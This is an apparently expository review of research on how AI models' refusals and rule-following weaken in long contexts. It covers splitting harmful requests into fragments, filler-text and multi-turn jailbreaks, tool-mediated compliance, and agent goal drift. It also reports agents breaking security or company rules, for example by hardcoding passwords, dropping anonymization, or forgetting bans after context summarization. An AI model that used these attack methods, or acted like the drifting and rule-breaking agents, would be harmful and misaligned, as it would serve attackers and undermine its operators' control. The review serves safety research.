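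The other benchmark, *LongSafetyBench* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), uses much longer texts. It has about 1,200 multiple-choice questions, with an average length of 41,889 words. Only two of the ten models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-turbo, chose the safe answer more than half the time. But the ten tasks include answering medical exam questions and counting the crimes mentioned in a text, so a low score can reflect poor reading rather than a failure to refuse. The benchmark also has no short versions of the same questions. The researchers instead compared their results with another organization's ranking of models on short prompts, which can't show how much less safe any model became with longer texts.

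In one test, Huang and colleagues hid a sentence in a long text and asked GPT-4-turbo about it. The model usually found a harmless recommendation for a day in San Francisco, but it was much more likely to report that the information was missing when the recommendation was to commit a crime. Huang and colleagues describe this as ignoring harmful content. The model could equally have found the sentence but avoided repeating it, in which case its safety training was still working but had made its answer false.

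Before building the benchmark, the researchers ran a small experiment in which they gave a Llama 2 7B chat model multiple-choice questions about safety, preceded by irrelevant text of different lengths. Its scores fell as the irrelevant text got longer. The team had extended the model's context window from 4,096 tokens to 16,000 but didn't report how it did on ordinary questions at those lengths. Small models also do much worse on harmless tasks when the input is long, so this result is weak evidence about refusals.

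### Why harmless examples had opposite effects

In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, harmless exchanges often made harmful answers more common. Dai and Patel found that harmless examples made Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B comply less often with harmful requests. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Kim and colleagues | Dai and Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Opening instruction | Safety rules no longer apply | None described |
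| Form of the examples | Text with "User" and "Assistant" labels | Earlier turns of the conversation |
| Main comparison | Harmless exchanges or no exchanges | More or fewer harmless examples alongside a fixed number of harmful ones |
| Longest context | About 128,000 tokens | At most about 64,000 tokens |
| Harmful requests | 50, chosen because models refused them | 1,404 from three benchmarks |

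The figure of 64,000 tokens is an estimate. In their tests with a fixed total, Dai and Patel used up to 128 examples and cut each one to 2,000 characters, or about 500 tokens.

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, and their results for this model disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Kim and colleagues' study, its rate of harmful answers rose from 2% with no examples to 22% after eight harmless ones, then fell to 5% after 64 and zero after 128. In both studies, beyond the first few examples, the model gave fewer harmful answers as the amount of harmless text grew.

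The conflict is mainly about those first few examples. A single harmless exchange of about 250 tokens raised Llama 3.1 70B's rate from 3% to 83%, so length can't have been the cause. The malicious instruction is a more likely cause. An ordinary exchange placed after it may make the prompt look less like an attack, or may show an assistant that has accepted the new rules and kept answering. Neither would happen in a conversation that starts without such an instruction.

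The format of the examples could explain why harmful ones worked so poorly. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama 3.1 8B largely stopped following harmful examples when invented labels replaced the special markers for turns. Plain text labels may have had a similar effect in Kim and colleagues' experiments, where the same model gave no harmful answers after 512 harmful examples. If so, the model may not have treated the examples as its own earlier behavior, and the finding that content hardly matters would not apply to examples formatted as real turns.

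The choice of questions also affected what each study could detect. In Dai and Patel's main comparison, the prompts included harmful examples that made Llama 3.1 8B comply more often, which left room for harmless examples to reduce compliance. With the 50 questions that models already refused, a protective effect would have been almost impossible to detect.

Harmless filler text can strengthen some jailbreaks, and some models fail when their context window is nearly full. There is little evidence that filler steadily weakens refusals in an otherwise ordinary conversation, apart from the results for Llama models in *LongSafety*.

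### An experiment that could separate length from content

A decisive experiment would give the same harmful requests to the same models at every length, from no filler to almost the full context window. It would pair each of two opening instructions, one ordinary and one malicious, with each of several kinds of filler of equal length. The filler should include random words, essays, and harmless exchanges presented both as real conversation turns and as labeled text. The experiment would include requests regardless of whether the models had refused them before.

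The most informative condition would pair an ordinary instruction with unrelated prose. If harmful answers became more common as the prose grew longer, length alone would be enough to weaken refusals. If they increased only with the malicious instruction, the filler would be strengthening an existing jailbreak. If they increased only after real harmless turns, that would suggest the model was learning to comply from those turns. Testing models with different maximum context lengths would show whether failures begin after a certain number of tokens or when the context window is nearly full.

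*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) partly follows this design. It keeps the harmful aim fixed while the surrounding text grows from 0 to 64,000 tokens, but the model has to piece that aim together from fragments.

Each condition would also need harmless requests of similar difficulty, and the judge would have to count refusals, usable harmful answers and confused responses separately. The team could also vary whether the filler comes before the instruction, which keeps the instruction close to the request, or between the two, which moves them apart.

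The number of requests matters because the effect may be small. To detect a rise in harmful answers from 2% to 5% by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need roughly 600 requests at each length, or fewer if they compared the same requests across lengths. With fifty requests, they could find a collapse like Llama 70B's at 128,000 tokens but could easily miss that smaller rise, which would still matter in a product with a billion users.

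## Requests whose harmful purpose must be pieced together

Some requests are recognizably harmful only after the model combines facts from different parts of a long document. A model will refuse them reliably only if its refusals generalize to harm it has to infer from separate pieces. The most direct test of this is *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, in which Fu, Shahgir and colleagues gave 15 models the same harmful requests whole and in fragments, with and without tens of thousands of tokens of unrelated text.

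### How the test works

The team took the first 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests from 2023, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite split each one in three ways. They placed the fragments at random points in text from old books. Every prompt ended with the same neutral question, which did not mention the harmful purpose. They tested contexts with no added text, with 16,000 tokens and with 64,000 tokens.

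A harmless purpose, making yogurt at home, illustrates the four conditions:

- Stated outright. Somewhere in the text is the complete request for a yogurt recipe.
- Two fragments. One lists milk and a spoonful of live culture, and the other describes keeping a mixture warm overnight.
- Three fragments in sequence. One says to heat the milk, the next says what to add to that milk once it cools, and the last says how to store the result.
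- Four fragments with a missing link. Two of them say that the process starts with milk and has to make it thick and sour. Together they imply fermentation, which neither names. The other two give the conditions that fermentation needs.

Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite also scored the answers from 1 to 5, where 5 means the answer completely fulfills the harmful request. The safety ratio is the share of answers that score below 5. It is more lenient than a refusal rate, because an answer with clearly prohibited content can score 4 and still count as safe. An answer also counts as safe if the model that wrote it failed to find the fragments.

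### Splitting the request mattered more than length

| How the purpose appears | Safety ratio, no added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two fragments | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three fragments in sequence | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four fragments with a missing link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

With no added text, even the simplest way of splitting a request lowered the average safety ratio by 40 percentage points, while adding 64,000 tokens to a request stated outright lowered it by only 5. Added length lowered the ratio more when the request was split. Averaged over the three kinds of split, the ratio fell from 55.6% to 43.2% at 16,000 tokens and 41.9% at 64,000, so about nine tenths of the decline came by 16,000 tokens.

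The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Four fragments, no added text | Four fragments, 16,000 tokens | Four fragments, 64,000 tokens | Stated outright, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 67% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 54% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93% | 48% | 37% | 98% |
| Qwen3-next-80B | 29% | 61% | 64% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 10% | 11% | 96% |
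| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 11% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 17% | 13% | 91% |

Each figure comes from 100 requests, so its margin of error can reach 10 points. On the hardest split, 12 of the 15 models had a lower safety ratio at 64,000 tokens than with no added text. Some models, such as GPT-4.1, already had low ratios without added text, so theirs could not fall much further. Qwen3-next's ratio more than doubled, but the model may have become worse at putting the fragments together rather than better at refusing. The test included none of the leading models of late 2026.

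Gemini 3 Flash also did badly on requests stated outright. Its safety ratio fell from 100% with no added text to 72% at 16,000 tokens and 55% at 64,000. It alone accounts for more than half of the average decline in that condition, and the other 14 models averaged 97% at 64,000 tokens. The filler-text experiments lacked a test that used unrelated prose without a malicious opening instruction, and these results help fill that gap. Most of the models handled openly harmful requests almost as safely with 64,000 tokens of filler as with none. However, the request was inside the book text, not in the user's final message.

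The pattern holds beyond the first 100 AdvBench requests. Across all 520, three open models averaged 81% on the split requests with no added text and 47% at 64,000 tokens. On 100 requests from HarmBench, GPT-oss-120b fell from 96% to 68% on the hardest split, and GPT-oss-20b fell from 92% to 51%. Having a different model write the fragments changed GPT-oss-20b's results by an average of only 3.4 points.

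### What else differs between the conditions

Whole and split requests also differ in how much harmful information the prompt contains, which confounds the comparison. When the request appears outright, the model must supply that information itself. In the split conditions, the fragments already contain much of it, as in the yogurt example. A model might therefore treat the task as summarizing a document, and its summary might tell an attacker little that was not already in the prompt.

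An extra condition with the same fragments plus a sentence stating their purpose could separate the two explanations. If models then refused, they probably failed before because they had to infer the purpose. If they still complied, the information in the fragments would be the more likely cause. The comparison across lengths does not have this problem, because the fragments are the same at every length.

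A separate AI judge confirmed that none of the 300 sets had a fragment that gave away the complete request, but 54% of the sets had at least one fragment with some sign of harm. In many of the models' failures, the input therefore probably contained such a sign. The three kinds of split differ in their number of fragments as well as in the reasoning they require, so the small differences between their results are weak evidence about the effect of harder reasoning.

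The type of harm made a larger difference. Averaged over all models, lengths and splits, the safety ratio was 33% for cybercrime and 62% for harassment, although both were about 97% when the request was stated outright. Cybercrime may have scored lower because the separate steps of a computer intrusion look much like ordinary technical work.

### Whether the models could find and combine the fragments

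Fu and colleagues wrote harmless counterparts of the requests and split them in the same ways, to check whether long contexts simply made the fragments hard to use. GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash worked out the harmless purpose in 95% to 100% of cases at every length. At 64,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash had a safety ratio of 2% on harmful requests in two or three fragments. These three models could evidently do the task, and they usually did it when the purpose was harmful. All the accuracies are multiples of 5%, which suggests as few as 20 harmless cases per condition, but the contrast is too large for that to matter.

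The same control casts some doubt on the figures for requests stated outright. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b responded correctly to only 75% of harmless requests that appeared whole, perhaps because a single sentence is easy to miss in a book. If it missed harmful requests as often, some of its 99% safety ratio in that condition came from requests it overlooked rather than refused.

The position of the fragments hardly mattered. GPT-oss-120b had similar safety ratios whether the fragments were near the beginning, middle or end, unlike the models that lost track of facts in the middle of a text in ordinary retrieval tests. The distance between fragments did matter for this model:

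| GPT-oss-120b, average of the three splits | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments next to each other | 92% | 87% | 79% |
| Fragments scattered through the text | 77% | 69% | 58% |

The safety ratio fell by 13 points as the surrounding text grew, even when the fragments were side by side, so greater distance between them can't explain the whole effect of length. For GPT-oss-20b, spacing made almost no difference on average.

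A further experiment suggests that models can often recognize the harm when told to look for it. The team added a system prompt telling the model to consider whether the combined information could be harmful. GPT-4.1's average safety ratio on split requests rose from 20% to 76%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 78% to 99%. GPT-5.2 also refused 13.3% of harmless but sensitive requests, up from 2.3%, so part of its gain may be general caution. GPT-4.1's false refusals fell slightly, from 3.3% to 1.7%, so general caution is unlikely to explain its much larger gain.

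Additional safety training carried over only partly to split requests. Fu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with two versions that other researchers had trained further for safety. Both methods raised the safety ratio on requests stated outright from 72% to 100%. On split requests, one method raised it from 34% to 82% and the other to 55%. The two versions also refused 41% and 36% of harmless requests in a separate test, compared with 1.6% for the original. Some of the improvement on split requests may therefore come from a greater tendency to refuse any request.

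### The effect of more reasoning

Many reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how much they write to themselves before answering. On split requests, higher effort made GPT-oss-120b safer, especially in long contexts:

| Reasoning effort | Safety ratio, no added text | Safety ratio, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

With no added text, high effort was hardly better than medium. At 64,000 tokens it was 23 points better, and the loss from length was 29 points at high effort, compared with 60 at low. Even so, the model fulfilled more than a third of the harmful requests at the highest setting. A safety test that uses short prompts at medium effort would miss most of this risk.

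The team also examined the written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens. At low effort, the model wrote an average of 311 characters, and in 73% of cases it combined the fragments without recognizing that the result was harmful. At high effort, it wrote about 12 times as much and did so in 13% of cases. Cases in which it complied but added a warning also fell, from 20% to 10%. Better recognition of harm is a natural explanation, although the written reasoning may not show what determined the answer.

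Long contexts may also reduce how much a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put Shakespeare's plays before difficult math problems. GPT-oss-120b's reasoning shrank from an average of 24,180 tokens to 11,876, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 64%. Much of the lost reasoning was checking. In one experiment on another model, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens of nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue. It stopped within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time when it was given only the problem, and 46% of the time when the context also included 16,000 tokens of plays.

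Shorter reasoning could explain part of the fall in safety ratios if models also check less for harm when the context is long. Rodionov and colleagues did not test harmful requests, so this link is speculative. An experimenter could test it by measuring reasoning length at each context length, then forcing the model to reason for as long in long contexts as it does in short ones.

Reasoning also appears to contribute little to refusals. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier for each of four open models, using the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifiers' balanced accuracy in predicting whether the model would eventually refuse was 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts. None of the four models became better at both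 refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Given these findings, more reasoning might not help models outside the GPT-oss family. GPT-oss-20b was the only one of the four models that refused more when it reasoned, while the other three complied more, and Fu and colleagues tested effort only on the two GPT-oss models. They also did not report false refusals at each effort level, so it is unclear whether GPT-oss became more discerning or only more cautious. However, Ri and colleagues did not vary the length of the context, so reasoning may matter more when a model has to assemble a request's purpose from fragments scattered through a book.

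### Harmful requests combined with tools

Safety training may also not cover tool use well. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the same harmful requests in several settings. A system prompt that only described an agent made little difference. Showing the models the relevant tools lowered refusal rates in all eight, even when the prompt asked for an ordinary written reply. When the models were also told to use the tools, refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower than in ordinary conversation. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of the requests in conversation, 40% when it could see the tools and 10% when told to use them.

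Tool descriptions are short compared with a book, so length is an unlikely cause. The models still represented the requests internally as harmful, but they needed a stronger signal of harm before they refused. This resembles the results with fragments, where models often complied despite having enough information to recognize the harm.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in five open models. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The requests in the tool setting also named the tools to use, so the wording changed along with the setting.

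Larger commercial models showed smaller effects in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, by Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), which tested 11 models on harmful questions about images, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text. With tools, the share of requests that the models failed to refuse rose from about 32% to 38% on average, and from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

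Takehi and colleagues suggest that tool output dilutes the original request as it accumulates. Failures became more common with each tool call, but this is weak evidence, since a model that refuses immediately has no reason to call a tool. A better test was to repeat the request and image just before the final answer, which reduced failures by 7.6%. The content of the tool output mattered little, since a fake zoom tool that returned the original image produced almost the same failure rate as a real one.

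Agents may also discover a harmful purpose only partway through a task. *When Refusals Fail* suggests this as a possible reason for the late refusals in its tests.

### Steps in separate sessions

An attacker can also split a task so that the model never has all of it in its context. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested seven agents on 253 harmful tasks, such as tampering with audit records. Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given them whole. When the researchers issued each task as a series of harmless-looking steps, these agents refused at some point in 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks. They fully completed 43% to 68% of the split tasks, compared with at most 2.8% of the whole ones.

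Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation history between steps, so the agents had much less information from which to infer the harmful purpose than models that received every fragment in one prompt. The agents' low refusal rates therefore do not show that refusals weaken in long contexts. A longer context might help here, because an agent with a record of the earlier steps could in principle recognize the purpose. However, Fu and colleagues' results suggest that the whole record would not be enough for many models.

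### Harmful requests in other languages

Safety training is also mostly in English, so a long document in another language would combine two unfamiliar conditions. Nobody appears to have published a test that varies both language and context length. Studies of language alone give mixed results. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refuse harmful requests less often in languages with little training data, although they still represent the harm internally, much as with tools. But *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in 10 languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

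A model may also give fewer harmful answers because it understands the requests poorly. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) tested conversations of several turns and found that answers were more often irrelevant or garbled in the languages with fewer harmful answers.

Exploiting two weaknesses at once does not necessarily make an attack more successful. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (Addagada, 2026), a small study of two Gemini models, found that asking for the answer in another language made an attack based on in-context learning less successful in 11 of 12 conditions. The effect of combining a long context with another language therefore can't be predicted by adding their separate effects.

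## Simulated long conversations and agent runs

A long conversation can make a model refuse more harmful requests. In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), seven models played fictional characters for 102 rounds of conversation. Each model's longest dialogue contained between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens. The models gradually dropped their characters and returned to their default behavior, refusing more unsafe requests than at the start. In other simulations, safety fell within a few turns. Distinguishing behavior learned in training from rules given only in the prompt makes these results easier to reconcile.

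### Characters that fade over 100 rounds

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A system prompt assigned each model one of eight characters, such as the vampire Lestat or the murderous computer HAL 9000, and told it to stay in character. In half of the dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in the other half the user asked ordinary questions that people had put to real chatbots, on topics such as recipes and travel plans. Each model also went through the same dialogues with no character assigned.

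The team generated each dialogue once, cut it at ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 102 rounds, and attached every test question to each version, because holding a new 102-round conversation for every question would have cost too much. The questions and their answers never became part of the dialogue, so one question could not influence the answer to the next. The safety questions came from XSTest, a set of 450 questions that combines unsafe ones with harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a Python script.

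At the start, models with a character refused fewer unsafe questions and more harmless ones than the same models without a character. They then refused more unsafe questions as both kinds of dialogue went on, until they matched or exceeded the models without a character. In the interviews, they also refused more harmless questions, so part of the improvement was general caution. In the dialogues with ordinary questions, they refused fewer harmless questions, so they had become better at distinguishing unsafe questions from harmless ones, which would be unlikely if the long context had merely confused them.

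The prompt specified the character, while the refusals came from training. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing dialogue dilutes the character description until the model returns to its trained behavior. The models' vocabulary supports this, since they used fewer words typical of their characters and more words typical of the default assistant as the dialogue grew. Larger models stayed in character better, and their refusals of unsafe questions rose less.

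This is the reverse of persona drift, in which a model moves away from its trained assistant character. If a long conversation weakens an instruction to play a villain, it may also weaken a developer's instruction never to discuss a customer's account with a stranger.

The rise in refusals probably overstates the gain in safety. The judge counted only explicit refusals, and some in-character answers were harmless. When asked how to snipe a local politician, a model playing Michael Scott, the manager from *The Office*, talked about exposing the politician's failings. One of the questions labeled unsafe is only about what kind of drug crack is. The dialogues were friendly throughout, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the user pushes toward harm.

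### Conversations that steer toward harm

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, using a method they call STAR. A second model wrote the user's messages and adapted each one to the tested model's earlier answers, for up to seven turns. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5, and a conversation counted as a safety failure if any answer received a 5. The table compares STAR with the most successful single-prompt attack on each model, using 50 HarmBench requests.

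| Model | Best single-prompt attack | STAR, up to seven turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 94.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.5% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | not reported | 96.1% |

Context length is unlikely to have caused these failures. Successful attacks on a second set of requests used about 29,000 input tokens on average. That total counts earlier turns again each time the model rereads them, so the actual contexts were shorter.

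The researchers also changed the history of some conversations while keeping the final message the same. Compliance dropped when they reordered the earlier turns. It also dropped when they inserted a refusal, especially late in the conversation. Wolf and colleagues' theory predicts the effect of the refusal, but the effect of order is harder to reconcile with it.

Li and colleagues measured an internal signal associated with refusal in Llama 3 8B. It was 2.35 for the original harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the steered conversation and roughly zero by the third. They conclude that safety can fail without gradual erosion, because the opening of the conversation causes most of the change and later turns keep the model from returning to refusal.

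The method kept the model's earlier refusals out of its context by replacing them with harmless text, an advantage that users of an ordinary chatbot lack. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better.

### More turns or more attempts

A seven-turn conversation gives an attacker seven chances to get a harmful answer, while a single prompt gives one. Multi-turn attacks may therefore work little better than repeated single prompts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that a higher success rate can come from more attempts as well as from a better attack.

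If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of seven succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^7.$$

A success rate of 34% per attempt is enough to reach STAR's 94.5% on GPT-4o, and 17.5% is enough to reach its 74% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best single-prompt attacks in the table do better than that in one attempt. Real attempts are not independent, however, because a model may refuse some requests every time, and repetition does not help with those.

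When Li and colleagues removed the history from STAR, turning each conversation into a series of separate prompts, the failure rate on Llama 3 8B fell by 25.5 percentage points, from 94% to about 69%. By this estimate, repeated attempts without any history account for nearly three quarters of the failures. Removing the option to retry a turn that had gone badly lowered the rate by 19.7 points, which also shows that extra attempts increase failures.

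Conversation history still made a substantial difference, and other evidence supports this. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that multi-turn conversations exposed more failures than single prompts when each had one attempt. Multi-turn attacks do not always do better, though. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the best single-prompt attack on GPT-4o did better than two of the five earlier multi-turn attacks.

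The argument about repeated attempts concerns attackers and has little relevance to a person who asks a dangerous question once, after hours of talking with a chatbot.

### Changes in stated beliefs

A model's stated beliefs can also change during a conversation in which no one tries to obtain harmful instructions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task that added text to the context, and then asked again. They also measured actions by giving the models tools whose use implied a position, such as support for veganism if a model booked a vegan restaurant.

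In the debates, two models argued opposite sides for ten rounds, on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests related to safety. The other tasks concerned politics. Models either read long political texts or researched the subject on the web, and answered 51 survey questions before and after. The figures show the share of positions that changed:

| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: actions | Reading: stated | Reading: actions | Research: stated | Research: actions |
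|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% | 9.5% | 23.6% |

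One-sided persuasion moved GPT-5 even further, changing 72.7% of its stated beliefs when the other model presented facts in favor of its position. Some changes in the table may be noise, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Noise can't explain much of the change in GPT-5's political answers after reading, because only 1.7% of them changed after research.

The debate figures include shifts toward refusing as well as toward answering, so they don't measure lost safety. The cases were also borderline, because Geng and colleagues chose safety requests that one model in a pair had answered and the other had refused. Claude often refused such requests during the debates, and the researchers say this made it more likely to persuade its opponent that a request was harmful. Some of GPT-5's changes may therefore have made it more cautious.

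The effect of length depended on the task. In conversations of two to ten rounds, stated beliefs changed early, while actions kept changing throughout. The reading task compared reading lengths of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. Longer conservative texts generally changed more of the models' answers. With progressive texts, any change usually came early. The models' initial answers leaned progressive, which left more room to move in the conservative direction.

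More reading also meant more exposure to one political viewpoint, so these results do not isolate the effect of length. Equally long texts on an unrelated subject would have made a useful comparison. The researchers masked up to 200 sentences closest in meaning to the survey questions, which had no consistent effect on how many answers changed. They conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than particular facts. This test used only ten survey topics and two models, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

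### Agents that lose sight of their goal

In agent runs, the model's own actions also accumulate in the context. Unlike the padding in *When Refusals Fail*, this record shows the model how it has been behaving. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) used it in *Technical Report* to study goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its system prompt.

Their agents managed a simulated investment fund with the goal of either maximizing profit or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Emails and news articles then pushed for the opposite goal without ordering the agent to change. The drift score compares two shares of the available budget:

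$$\text{drift} = \phi_b - \phi_e$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share that the agent invests in line with its goal when nobody pressures it, and $\phi_e$ is the same share during the test. If the agent invests 80% in line with its goal without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. Negative results count as zero.

When the system prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.93. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent to ignore the competing goal completely, greatly reduced the drift. The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, values that developers train models to have.

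In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resumed investing in low-emission companies in all 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few old holdings. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

Two further experiments tested whether length caused the drift. In one, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token, keeping the context the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly all cases. In the other, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and actions with random strings. Drift rose with the number of replaced steps, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behavior. But an agent that copied random strings would make no trades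 and receive the maximum drift score, so a high score in that test does not show that the agent had adopted another goal. Most of the correlations between this test and the original drift were also too weak to be statistically significant, and the team calls the evidence only suggestive.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test with newer models and found stronger evidence for copying. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Several models continued in the wrong direction, and only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the original goal. Since the models that continued drifting had held to the goal through 30 steps of their own, the content of the inherited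 record explains their drift better than its length does.

In the longest takeover test, which included a planned change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others recognized the right goal and invested new money correctly but did not sell the old holdings, which may be poor execution rather than a change of aim. When the agents instead had to rank patients in an emergency room, nearly all recovered from a weaker model's mistakes.

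Drift does not always make an agent less safe. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 12 tasks under a rule in the system prompt. Some rules favored security or privacy, while others opposed them, for example by requiring the agent to write passwords directly into the code. Comments in the code argued against whichever rule applied.

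GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly broke the rules that conflicted with security or privacy. When a rule put speed ahead of security and comments favored security, GPT-5 mini went from no violations at the start to breaking the rule in every run by the ninth task. Both models rarely broke rules that protected security or privacy, but comments could lead Grok Code Fast 1 to stop anonymizing users' data.

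As with the fictional characters, values from training usually overrode instructions in the prompt. An attacker could also exploit this by using a false security warning to persuade an agent to ignore a legitimate order. Most violations occurred with the comments present, and each new task added more comments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of persuasion.

### Prohibitions during long tool use

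Models follow some instructions for longer than others. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, compared rules that required something with rules that forbade something. Twelve models investigated a simulated software failure for 5 to 25 turns, with contexts of up to about 35,000 tokens. In the second turn, they read a file with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At the end, the user asked for a detailed report on the failure.

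Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the required incident number every time. Two of the other three models with detailed results also followed requirements more reliably than prohibitions. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any length.

Gamage attributes the decline to the rules receiving less attention as tokens accumulate, but the controls only partly support this. In the main condition, the model also received about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools. These descriptions increased the share of reports that met every requirement but broke a prohibition, by 12.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. When Gamage replaced them with slightly longer, neutral tool descriptions, most or all of the increase disappeared. For these two models, the content of the added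 text mattered more than its length. Gamage did not run this control on the models with the clearest decline, including Mistral.

Another possible explanation is that the model copies its earlier responses. Every one of them included an incident number, which gave the model a pattern to continue, whereas obeying a prohibition produces no text to copy. The final request may also have made the prohibitions harder to follow, because detailed reports are often written with bullet points and headings.

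Gamage tested only formatting rules because they do not overlap with safety training, and argues that a ban on disclosing passwords has the same structure. But many models have been trained to protect passwords, and that training might keep them from disclosing passwords even after they stop following the written rule, a possibility Gamage did not test.

### Rules lost when the context is summarized

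When a long-running agent's context approaches its limit, the software around the model often replaces older text with a summary, a process called compaction. According to *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), compaction usually starts once the history reaches $\alpha L_{\max}$ tokens, where $L_{\max}$ is the size of the context window and $\alpha$ is a chosen fraction. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, an agent with a one-million-token window summarizes at 800,000 tokens. Some developers start much earlier, at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, to save computation.

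When a model's conversation history is summarized, any rule the summary omits is gone from the context. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks, each with a rule stated early, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and a later request that would break it. No model broke a rule when it had the full history, but after one round of summarizing, models broke rules in 30% of cases. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 and zero for GLM-5.1. The main analysis found no violations when the summary kept the rule, compared with a rate of 38% when the summary dropped it.

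Violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points, while violations of rules that matched the models' safety training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by an average of 6 points. Most of this failure therefore comes from losing information rather than trained caution. Sending a contract to an outside lawyer, for example, is reasonable unless one knows that the company forbids it. Models that never received the rules broke them in 47% of cases.

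Chen also separated the model that wrote the summary from the model that acted on it. The table gives violation rates for the company-specific rules, with 15 runs for each combination:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

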